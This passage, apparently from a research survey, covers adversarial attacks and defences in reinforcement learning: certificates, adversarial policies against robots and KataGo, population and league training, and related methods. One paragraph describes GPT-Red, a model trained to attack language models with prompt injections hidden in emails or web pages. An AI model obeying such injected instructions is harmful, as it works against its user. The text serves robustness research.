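| 0.5σ | 87% |
| σ | 74% |
| 2σ | 36% |
| 4σ | 1% |

More noise makes the guarantee fall more slowly, but the agent has to act on noisy observations even when nobody attacks. This usually lowers its nominal return.

The user must estimate p from many noisy episodes and subtract a margin for chance. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a common formula for this margin, 99% confidence requires about 26,500 episodes for a margin of one percentage point and about 1,060 for a margin of five.

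### Certificates for a cautious user

An average return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September, certify a measure that gives bad episodes more weight:

−(1/b) × log( average of exp(−b × return) )

The number b sets the degree of caution. If a policy earns 10 or 2 with equal probability, its average return is 6, but with b = 0.6 this measure is 3.1. The measure has the same form as the softened worst case in robust planning, where the adversary incurs a penalty for changing the probabilities.

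To calculate a certificate, the method replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to search. A total change of at most ε can shift the probability distribution over episodes by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 in total variation distance. The method finds the worst such shift, then uses sampled episodes and Hoeffding's inequality to obtain a bound that holds with 99% confidence. For some budgets, it uses a more precise measure of distance than total variation.

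Li, Panda and Xiang derive their bound by assuming that the attacker changes only the first observation. That assumption would exclude most of the attacks in the earlier tests, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem suggests that the bound also holds when the attacker spreads the same total change over the episode.

The experiments covered a simulated lunar landing, balancing a pole and deciding when to repair a machine. Policies trained to be cautious generally had higher certificates than ordinary ones. In the landing task, the certificate rose as b increased from 0.3 to 0.7 in training but fell at 0.8, where the policy had become too cautious. In the repair task, a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in reading its condition is less likely to change the decision.

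The advantage was clearest at large budgets, but certificates are not very informative there. The landing agent's noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the budgets went up to 1. Under the formula, an attacker with a budget of only 0.2 can already move 95% of the probability. The certificate is then close to the lowest return the noisy agent earns, so a higher certificate mainly shows that the agent's worst episodes are less bad.

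These budgets are also much smaller than those used to test defended robots. On Walker2D, an attacker may change each of 17 numbers by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps, a total distance of about 6.5. Even the 74% guarantee in the table would then require adding noise with a standard deviation of 6.5 to every number. The robot's joint angles vary by only a few radians, so an agent could hardly learn to walk with that much noise.

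## Why do strong self-play agents lose to opponents that play badly?

Doing well against copies of itself in self-play doesn't make an agent hard to beat, even though its opponent in every training game was trying to win. This is true even in games where an opponent can only make legal moves and can't falsify the agent's observations or change the laws of physics.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, the *exploitability* of a policy π is the amount it loses, compared with the equilibrium value of the game, when the opponent plays the best possible response:

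exploitability of π = equilibrium value − return of π against its best response

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point and a loss −1. The equilibrium value is 0.

| Policy | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | Anything | 0 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | Always paper | 0.25 |
| Always paper | Always scissors | 1 |

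Suppose all the early versions of a self-play agent used only rock and paper. A new version that always plays paper never loses to any of them, and it beats every version that sometimes plays rock. But it loses every game to an opponent that always plays scissors. If training continues, later versions may switch to scissors, then rock, then paper again. Each version beats the one before but is no harder to exploit. *ApproxED* (2023) notes that earlier methods for finding equilibria usually cycle or diverge.

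Games like this are *non-transitive*, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Self-play can still solve them in the ideal case where each new version is an exact best response to the average of all earlier versions, because that average approaches the equilibrium. But a neural network finds only approximate best responses, and in a large game it never encounters most positions.

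### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

Calculating an exact best response to an agent means going through every position the game can reach, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead trains an attacker against a fixed agent. The attacker's results give only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because a stronger attacker may exist.

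In small games, the researchers could compare this bound with the exact exploitability. Against an agent that played at random, the attacker found 94% of the exploitability in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc, a toy version of poker. In a simplified form of Texas hold'em, it found only 69% for an agent that always calls, while a simpler attack designed for poker found 99%.

A failed attack is even less informative. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of a self-play agent but not the versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker, which started with random play, never beat the later versions during training and so had no wins to learn from. Those versions may therefore have had weaknesses that it missed.

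Ordinary matches can also hide weaknesses. In Leduc poker, a program very close to equilibrium played against an agent trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and won only 30% as much as a best response would have. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than one that played at random.

Exploitability measures how much an agent loses to the opponent best suited to beating it. In chess or Go, a strong program with a single losing line has the same exploitability as one that always resigns, because such an opponent beats both every time. The amount of training an attacker needs helps to distinguish them.

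### Robots that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that controlled simulated robots in two-player contests. The agents had trained by self-play against random older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. They froze each agent and used PPO to train an adversary against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the agent's own training. The adversary could observe the agent's behaviour but had no access to its network.

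In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. The adversary, playing the blocker, never stood up. It fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of the games, while an ordinary blocker won 47%.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observations of its opponent with fixed numbers that described a typical starting position.

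| | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner observes the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner can't observe the blocker | 78% | About 1% |

When the runner could not observe the blocker, it did much worse against an ordinary opponent but was almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary therefore won through its posture's effect on the runner's observations rather than by physically blocking it.

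Blockers that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough. The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling between humanoids, where lying down loses the game and the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One agent fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent observes only 15 numbers about a four-legged opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. But the two bodies differ in many other ways, including how easily they fall.

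The researchers then retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate dropped to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer deal with an ordinary blocker. One retrained against both did better, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before the retraining.

New adversaries trained from scratch against both retrained runners won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. However, they won by lying where the runner would trip over them. Retraining had apparently removed the weakness that let an opponent win without touching the runner, which gave Gleave and colleagues some hope for adversarial training on a larger scale.

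These robots were far from expert, so their weaknesses might have disappeared as they became more skilled. Researchers could test this in Go, where programs already played better than any human.

### How a Go program chooses a move

In Go, two players, black and white, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board with 19 lines in each direction. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A lone stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. Players call a group *dead* if it can't avoid capture and *alive* if the opponent can never capture it. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins, after white receives a few extra points for moving second.

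AlphaZero and the programs modelled on it use a *policy network*, which gives each legal move a probability of being a good choice, and a *value network*, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. The two are usually parts of one larger network. The program looks ahead using *Monte Carlo tree search*. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The networks evaluate that position, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there.

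At each point along the line, when it is the program's own turn to move, the search follows the move with the highest score:

score = average value + α × policy probability × √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the number of positions the search has examined beyond this point, n is the number it has examined after the move in question, and α determines how much the search explores. The last term favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search works the same way but looks for the moves that are worst for the program. Each examined position counts as one *visit*, and the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

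The search therefore depends on the network that guides it. Suppose α is 1 and the search has tried only move A, which has an average value of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.5. Move B has a provisional value of 0.5 and a policy probability of 0.001. The search won't try B until it has made about 11,000 visits, even if B is the only winning move.

During self-play, the policy network learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value network learns to predict who will win. As the networks improve, so does the search, which then provides better training examples.

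### Training an adversary against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They estimate that without search, KataGo's network plays like a weak professional, and that the program is superhuman when it searches more than about 128 visits per move.

Their adversary trained much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's parameters. When the adversary's search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's policy network to predict the reply. This prediction left out KataGo's own search because simulating that search at every step would have taken too much computation.

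The adversary began with a random network, which would have lost nearly every game against the full program. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early version of KataGo without search. Once the adversary was winning more than half its games, they moved it to a later version. After it reached the strongest version, they increased KataGo's search step by step to 131,072 visits per move.

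The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, and the researchers blocked this tactic with a fixed rule. They then trained a second adversary, which learned the *cyclic attack*, in which it surrounds and captures a ring-shaped group that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. The table shows how often the second adversary beat KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

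| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so that much search is impractical in normal play.

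More search did help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, found the last position where KataGo could still have won in each of ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the adversary had also learned to set traps that took more moves to play out. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves in games against weaker search. Even with a billion visits per position, KataGo chose a losing move in each of five decisive positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits.

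The adversary played poor Go. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the online Go server KGS and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at a disadvantage in the KGS games because its search predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed the result much, because the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

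KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, meaning that such cycles matter less, which would make self-play safer for strong programs. This result shows that a large exception can remain even at superhuman strength.

### One game, move by move

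*Game analysis*, from FAR AI, where several members of the team worked, describes a typical game. KataGo played black with 1,600 visits against an earlier version of the adversary.

| Move | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | White had opened badly, and KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90%. |
| 20 | White began building a small square of four stones that a normal player would consider dead. |
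| 21–73 | White played mostly near the edges, which left black in control of the centre. |
| 74 | White began using the "dead" stones to help surround black's stones in the top left. |
| 75–188 | Black's stones joined up into a ring around the square, while white slowly closed in from outside. |
| 189 | White made the capture of the ring unavoidable. |
| 298 | The game ended, and white won by 83.5 points. |

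A ring has liberties on its inner and outer sides. The white stones inside limit the inner ones, and the white stones outside take away the outer ones. Until move 189, black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. According to FAR AI, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move.

KataGo's early confidence was reasonable because white was far behind, but it wrongly treated the ring as safe. In most of the games the adversary won, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move just before it.

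In another game, KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, and its estimated chance of winning swung back and forth. The estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, then rose above 99% at move 254. It fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and dropped below 1% for the last time at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move and won by 140.5 points. Looking ahead sometimes revealed the danger, but the estimate could be wrong again two moves later.

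### Does the attacker need a frozen copy?

One objection is that these attacks give the adversary an unrealistic advantage. It played about a million training games against an opponent that never learned from its defeats, and it could query that opponent's network at will. A human champion might also have weaknesses that somebody could find under those conditions. Gleave and colleagues reply that an opponent that doesn't change is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then stop changing it so that further training can't introduce new faults. Anyone can also download KataGo and run a private copy.

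The adversary depended heavily on the program it had trained against. It won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, but without further training it won only 6.1% (8 of 132) against Leela Zero and 3.5% (5 of 142) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, though even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

A stronger reply is that people learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine did so after studying records of the adversary's games. Pelrine set up a small group for the program to surround, enclosed the resulting ring from outside, and secured the capture before the program defended. Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

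Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. FAR AI's *Human games* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program set up by someone outside the team. JBXKata005 was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. In the one loss, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would almost never lose. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, but Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits in those games.

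*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that other players have since used the attack against more programs, including Sai and Fine Art. An attacker can therefore develop a method against a program that is freely available and use it on one that isn't.

But these players didn't discover the weakness themselves. Go enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their adversary did. The adversary needed long access to a frozen copy of KataGo to find the attack, but a skilled player could then learn it from the game records.

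## Does training against a population of opponents remove the weaknesses?

A population can include opponents trained to find the agent's weaknesses, as well as copies of the agent. It can also keep old opponents so that the agent doesn't forget how to beat them. Somebody must decide which opponents to add and how often the agent should face each one.

### One loop behind several methods

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that several older methods are versions of a single loop, which they called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response. Each player starts with at least one known policy, and the loop then repeats three steps:

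1. Play the known policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture for each player, meaning a probability of using each of its policies.
3. Train a new policy that does as well as possible against the opponent's mixture, and add it to the known policies.

The methods differ in how they choose the mixture of opponent policies to train against. If the mixture contains only the newest policy, training on rock-paper-scissors cycles forever. *Fictitious play* gives every earlier policy the same probability. *Double oracle* uses the equilibrium of the smaller game in which both players can use only their known policies. GRAD, the defence against gradually changing false observations, uses double oracle.

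Suppose both players know only rock. Double oracle then proceeds as follows.

| Known moves | Equilibrium among them | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | No move gains anything | 0 |

Adding paper to the population doesn't reduce exploitability, because the players switch from always playing rock to always playing paper. Exploitability falls only once the population also includes scissors.

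Fictitious play doesn't require calculating an equilibrium, but it takes longer. Starting from rock, it adds paper three times before it switches to scissors, assuming it keeps its current move when two are equally good. After ten moves, it has added one rock, three papers and six scissors. An opponent that always plays rock would earn an average of 0.3 points per game against this mixture. The mixture approaches a third of each move only gradually.

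### What is lost when best responses are learned?

With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many policies. This is because each round adds a new policy unless the players are already at an equilibrium, and there are only finitely many policies to add.

However, it may take a very long time. A game with 20 situations and three choices in each has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, and in the worst case the loop has to add them all. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that the equilibria of many games use far fewer.

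Exact best responses also measure progress, because they reveal the current mixture's exploitability after every round.

As with GRAD, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the loop can seem finished when the new policy is just badly trained. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that this training needs a lot of data and may not find a good response, especially in complex tasks. According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), PSRO still converges as long as it keeps adding new policies for each player, but this result describes the limit, so an experimenter can't use it to decide when to stop.

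Filling in the table of results also takes a lot of computation. With 50 policies per player, the table has 2,500 entries, and each entry requires enough games for a reliable average. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the method's main use of computation. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) states that the theoretical guarantees don't extend beyond two-player zero-sum games.

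Lanctot and colleagues tested learned responses in laser tag, a game in which two agents move around a grid and earn points by hitting each other with a light beam. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs of ordinary training, the agents earned 34% to 72% less than with the opponents they had trained against. Agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO earned only 5.5% to 15% less. Training against a population therefore prepared agents well for unfamiliar opponents, though none of these opponents had trained to exploit them.

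In Leduc, a toy version of poker, exploitability fell quickly at first and then levelled off. A neural-network version of fictitious play ended with lower exploitability than PSRO. But PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents, so judging by those results alone would have favoured the more exploitable method.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known agent trained with a population is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while much of the map stays hidden. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019) first trained networks to imitate players in 971,000 recorded human games, then trained 12 agents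 by reinforcement learning in a *league*.

| Type of agent | Number | Main opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and all past players | To win against everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | To find strategies that no one in the league can beat |

From time to time, the league saved a frozen copy of each agent as a new player. It produced almost 900 players over the 44 days of training.

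A main exploiter joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. It then restarted from the policy that imitated humans. League exploiters had a 25% chance of restarting each time they added a player. An exploiter doesn't need to play well in general, and restarting makes it more likely to find a different weakness.

The league chose many of the matches with a formula called *prioritised fictitious self-play*. If agent A is learning, its probability of facing player B is

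f(chance that A beats B) / sum of f(chance that A beats C) over all available players C

With f(x) = (1 − x)^p, A mostly plays opponents it has trouble beating, and a larger p shifts the matches further toward them. With f(x) = x(1 − x), A mostly plays opponents at about its own level, which helps an agent that would otherwise lose nearly every game. The table shows the probabilities for four possible opponents, using p = 2.

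| A's chance of winning | Equal probabilities | Favouring difficult opponents | Favouring similar opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

The preference for difficult opponents matters most when a damaging strategy is rare. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against 899 players but always loses to one exploiter. If every player were equally likely to be chosen, the agent would meet the exploiter once in 900 games. Under the formula with p = 2, the agent would meet the exploiter in about one game in ten. As Vinyals and colleagues note, this makes the training objective similar to max-min, whereas equal probabilities favor a good average result.

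Main agents played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against all past players, chosen by the formula. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. When there were no such opponents, main agents used this 15% for self-play as well.

### What did each part of the league contribute?

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in shorter training runs, on one map with only Protoss players. They compared ways of choosing opponents using Elo ratings, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

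| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | About 70% |
| Difficult past players | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Half self-play, half difficult past players | 1,540 | About 70% |

Training on a mixture of self-play and games against past players produced a strong agent that avoided forgetting how to beat old opponents. Self-play alone produced an agent almost as strong but much more likely to forget. Playing only past players avoided the forgetting but produced weaker agents.

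Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Under the usual Elo formula, this 284-point gain corresponds to winning about 84% of games against an agent with the original rating. The exploiters therefore exposed particular weaknesses and also made the main agents stronger in general play.

The final agents played on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Their ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg placed them above 99.8% of ranked human players. The agents used anonymous accounts, and the researchers stopped an earlier test when people began to recognise the program, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues state that these games don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people could play it repeatedly.

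In the league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that weaknesses in the main agents became harder to find. But all the exploiters started from the same imitation of human play and had limited time before they restarted, so they could have missed weaknesses that took longer to find or required very unusual play.

### How much harder does a larger population make an attack?

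In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this directly by training new attackers against finished agents. They had trained each agent against n opponents that differed only in their random initial weights. The agent and its opponents took turns learning. Each opponent received as much training as the agent, so the total compute was n + 1 times that needed to train the agent alone.

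In this zero-sum version of laser tag, a player lost a point when it was hit. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps, and attackers then trained against frozen copies of them. On average, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps to start winning. Training a defender with 80 opponents took 81 times as many steps, about 2 billion in total, but attackers then needed almost twice as many steps to start winning. Larger populations generally helped more, but the gains shrank as the population grew.

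Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents too, on average. Against the self-play agents, their average results got worse after about 20 million steps. Attack training was unstable against those agents, some of which were robust while others were easy to beat. The decline doesn't show that self-play was the better defence, because a real attacker could save its best version and stop training there.

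The other game, Simple Push, has far fewer possible strategies. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. At first, attackers failed to beat the self-play agents. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. An ideal agent would ignore these messages, but when there were 50 possible messages, attackers learned to confuse their opponents with them. Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and using 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further benefit.

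Czempin and Gleave suggest that how large the population must be depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, rather than on how many numbers describe its state. This would also fit the results on Hopper, where three disturbance agents were enough. For a complex game, nobody knows the number of broad strategies in advance, so it is hard to tell when a population is large enough.

A weakness may also depend on the situation rather than on an unusual opponent. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used a method called MADRID to search for such situations in simulated football, testing a strong program called TiZero. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas by the ball's position. It repeatedly alters a starting position and keeps the version in which TiZero falls furthest short of a reference policy. The search found weaknesses all over the pitch, including some that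 involved the offside rule.

### Attackers that the training didn't include

PATROL, a 2023 defence, was designed to provably protect agents against adversarial policies in two-player games. Like the methods that let an agent anticipate its adversary, it treats training as a leader-follower game. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a small StarCraft battle. The defended agent won 98% of games without an attack and 82% under attack. When the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them, its win rate fell to 38%.

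This test went beyond what PATROL was designed for. PATROL assumes a zero-sum game between one agent and one opponent, and Peng and colleagues agree that it works well under those conditions if the defender knows about the attacker in advance. Their attackers were *neutral agents*, which belong to neither side and take no direct part in the task. In traffic, for example, a neutral agent could be another car that never touches the car under attack but causes it to make a mistake by how it moves.

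A neutral attacker may not know the other agent's reward, so Peng and colleagues rewarded it for visible signs of that agent's failure, such as damage and delay, instead of using the negative of that agent's reward. Since the attacker might see only part of the scene, a network with memory estimated this reward from what the attacker had observed so far. The attack reduced win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, and success by 80% in a highway task and 40% at a road junction.

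Retraining the StarCraft agents against fixed neutral attackers raised their win rate under attack from 0 to 80% on one map, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. The retrained runner in the robot contests had a similar problem when it practised only against its adversary. Training against a population that mixes ordinary and hostile play might reduce this loss, but only if its designers think to include third parties.

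### Should the agent keep practising against old adversaries?

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) compared three answers to this question. Turning a wind turbine slightly away from the wind can steer its wake past the turbine behind it and raise their combined output. The researchers trained a controller for two simulated turbines while an adversary falsified the sensor readings. For example, the reported wind direction could be off by up to 10 degrees.

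In the *arms race*, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In the *pool*, each new controller trained against all earlier adversaries and ordinary random errors. In *joint training*, the controller and the adversary learned at the same time.

The best arms-race controller outperformed the others in the final comparison. Even under the most damaging attack tested, the turbines produced 7.9% more power than they would have by simply facing the wind, whereas with a controller trained only on random sensor errors, they produced 39% less.

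This seems to favour throwing old adversaries away, but the evidence is weak. Quick and colleagues chose the best arms-race controller after seeing its results, and controllers from several other rounds had lost the ability to handle accurate readings or random errors. The pool produced the best controllers for accurate readings in almost every round. The final comparison also used adversaries left over from training instead of new ones trained against the chosen controllers. The researchers warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

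An attacker can also become too specialised if it always faces the same defender. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model of the same name to attack other language models while those models learned to resist. Most of the attacks were *prompt injections*, which hide instructions in material such as an email or a web page so that the model follows them instead of its user. In early experiments with one defender, the attackers often narrowed to a few strategies. With many defenders, the attacker learned to look for each model's weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one model often failed on others. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test on tasks kept out of training, where GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to each model, it succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. This is good evidence that GPT-5.6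 resists GPT-Red, but a different kind of attacker might do better, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

### When the other player is a partner

An agent that works with people also needs to cope with unfamiliar behaviour. But if an adversary plays the agent's partner and is trained to minimise their shared reward, the adversary learns to sabotage the task. An agent trained with such partners learns little about working with people, who want to succeed but may do things differently.

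*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by having the adversary maximise regret instead. The paper defines regret as a partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. The scores below are invented examples for two cooks in the game Overcooked.

| Partner | With its own copy | With the agent | Regret |
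|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes soup in an unfamiliar way | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Helps only after a secret signal | 100 | 0 | 100 |

As in the highway task, an adversary rewarded for regret gains nothing by making success impossible. But a partner can still recognise a copy of itself by a secret signal and sabotage everyone else, which produces the highest regret in the table.

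The method, GOAT, prevents this with a second restriction. The researchers first trained a network to imitate many kinds of cooperative play. A short list of numbers fed to the network determines how the partner behaves. They then froze the network and let the adversary choose only the list. The adversary could search for partners that the agent worked with badly, but it couldn't train them to sabotage the game.

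In games with real people, GOAT's agent cooperated better than agents from five other methods. However, the imitation network limits how varied the agent's training partners can be, and that network learned from simulated players. The agent could still cooperate poorly with people who behave very differently from those players.

### Is a population necessary?

Several strong agents have trained without a league. DeepNash (2022) reached a top level in Stratego, a board game in which players can't identify each other's pieces. It trained by self-play, with a regularisation penalty that kept the policy from changing too much or becoming too predictable.

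The wind game, where the return is xy and ordinary steps spiral outward, shows why such a penalty can stop players from going round in circles. Suppose each player receives a small penalty for choosing a large number, so that steps of size 0.1 become

new x = x + 0.1(y − 0.1x)

new y = y − 0.1(x + 0.1y)

Each step now brings the players about 0.5% closer to the equilibrium. In most games, a penalty also moves the equilibrium slightly, so the penalty has to be small or change during training.

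Rudolph and colleagues compared simple training methods with more elaborate ones in a large 2025 study of games with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that, in this study, ordinary policy-gradient methods with simple regularisation matched or beat PSRO and fictitious play after careful tuning. This is important evidence because the study measured exploitability on standard test games instead of only letting the agents play each other.

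Straka and colleagues then tried plain self-play on a larger game. In Generals.io, two players expand their territory on a grid, see only the area around it and try to capture each other's base. The agent always played against its current self, using PPO with a bonus for unpredictable actions. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and it did not train on human games. The two bases started close enough together that even a random player would sometimes win, and the distance grew as the agent improved.

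After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first on the public ladder in each of ten weekly standings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent by two of the researchers had used human games, extra rewards and a population, but reached only the top 25. The new agent also had a different network and a much faster simulator, so the comparison doesn't show that the population was useless.

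The matches show that plain self-play can produce a superhuman player, but they are much weaker evidence about exploitability. The best human won 26% of 256 games. Because the game has hidden information, some of these wins may have been luck, while others may have come from a weakness in the agent, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Training a new attacker against a frozen copy of the agent would be a more direct test. Ding's dissertation *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes a chapter on fighting games, evaluates agents using both match ratings and a separate test of exploitability.

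## How far did the patches to KataGo hold?

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports new attacks that got past every defence tested, even though KataGo was an unusually good candidate for adversarial training. The program was already superhuman, and people could easily teach a novice to stop the cyclic attack. Fixing the weakness also didn't have to make KataGo worse at ordinary Go, since a perfect player would beat weak and strong opponents alike. The researchers chose Go partly for these reasons.

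### A rule against passing too early

The first patch dealt with the pass attack, which Wang and colleagues discovered before the cyclic attack. At the end of a game, human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo played under computer Go rules, which count every stone still on the board as alive. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. The scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring the area around them, so the adversary won.

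Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of its games to this adversary, which had trained with about 0.1% of KataGo's compute. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's search exactly instead of predicting KataGo's replies from the policy network.

Wang and colleagues stopped the attack with a hand-written rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside completely secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when each used 2,048 visits.

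A program can check exactly whether its territory is secure in this sense, but it has no equally simple way to check whether a large ring-shaped group will survive. KataGo's developer, David Wu, therefore tried to remove the program's weakness with such groups through training.

### Starting games from ring positions

In mid-December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. KataGo plays both sides from there, so its networks learn from games in which one side can capture a ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues call this *positional adversarial training*. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more such positions.

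Wu had used the same technique for other blind spots. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions it would rarely reach by itself, including a notoriously difficult opening sequence.

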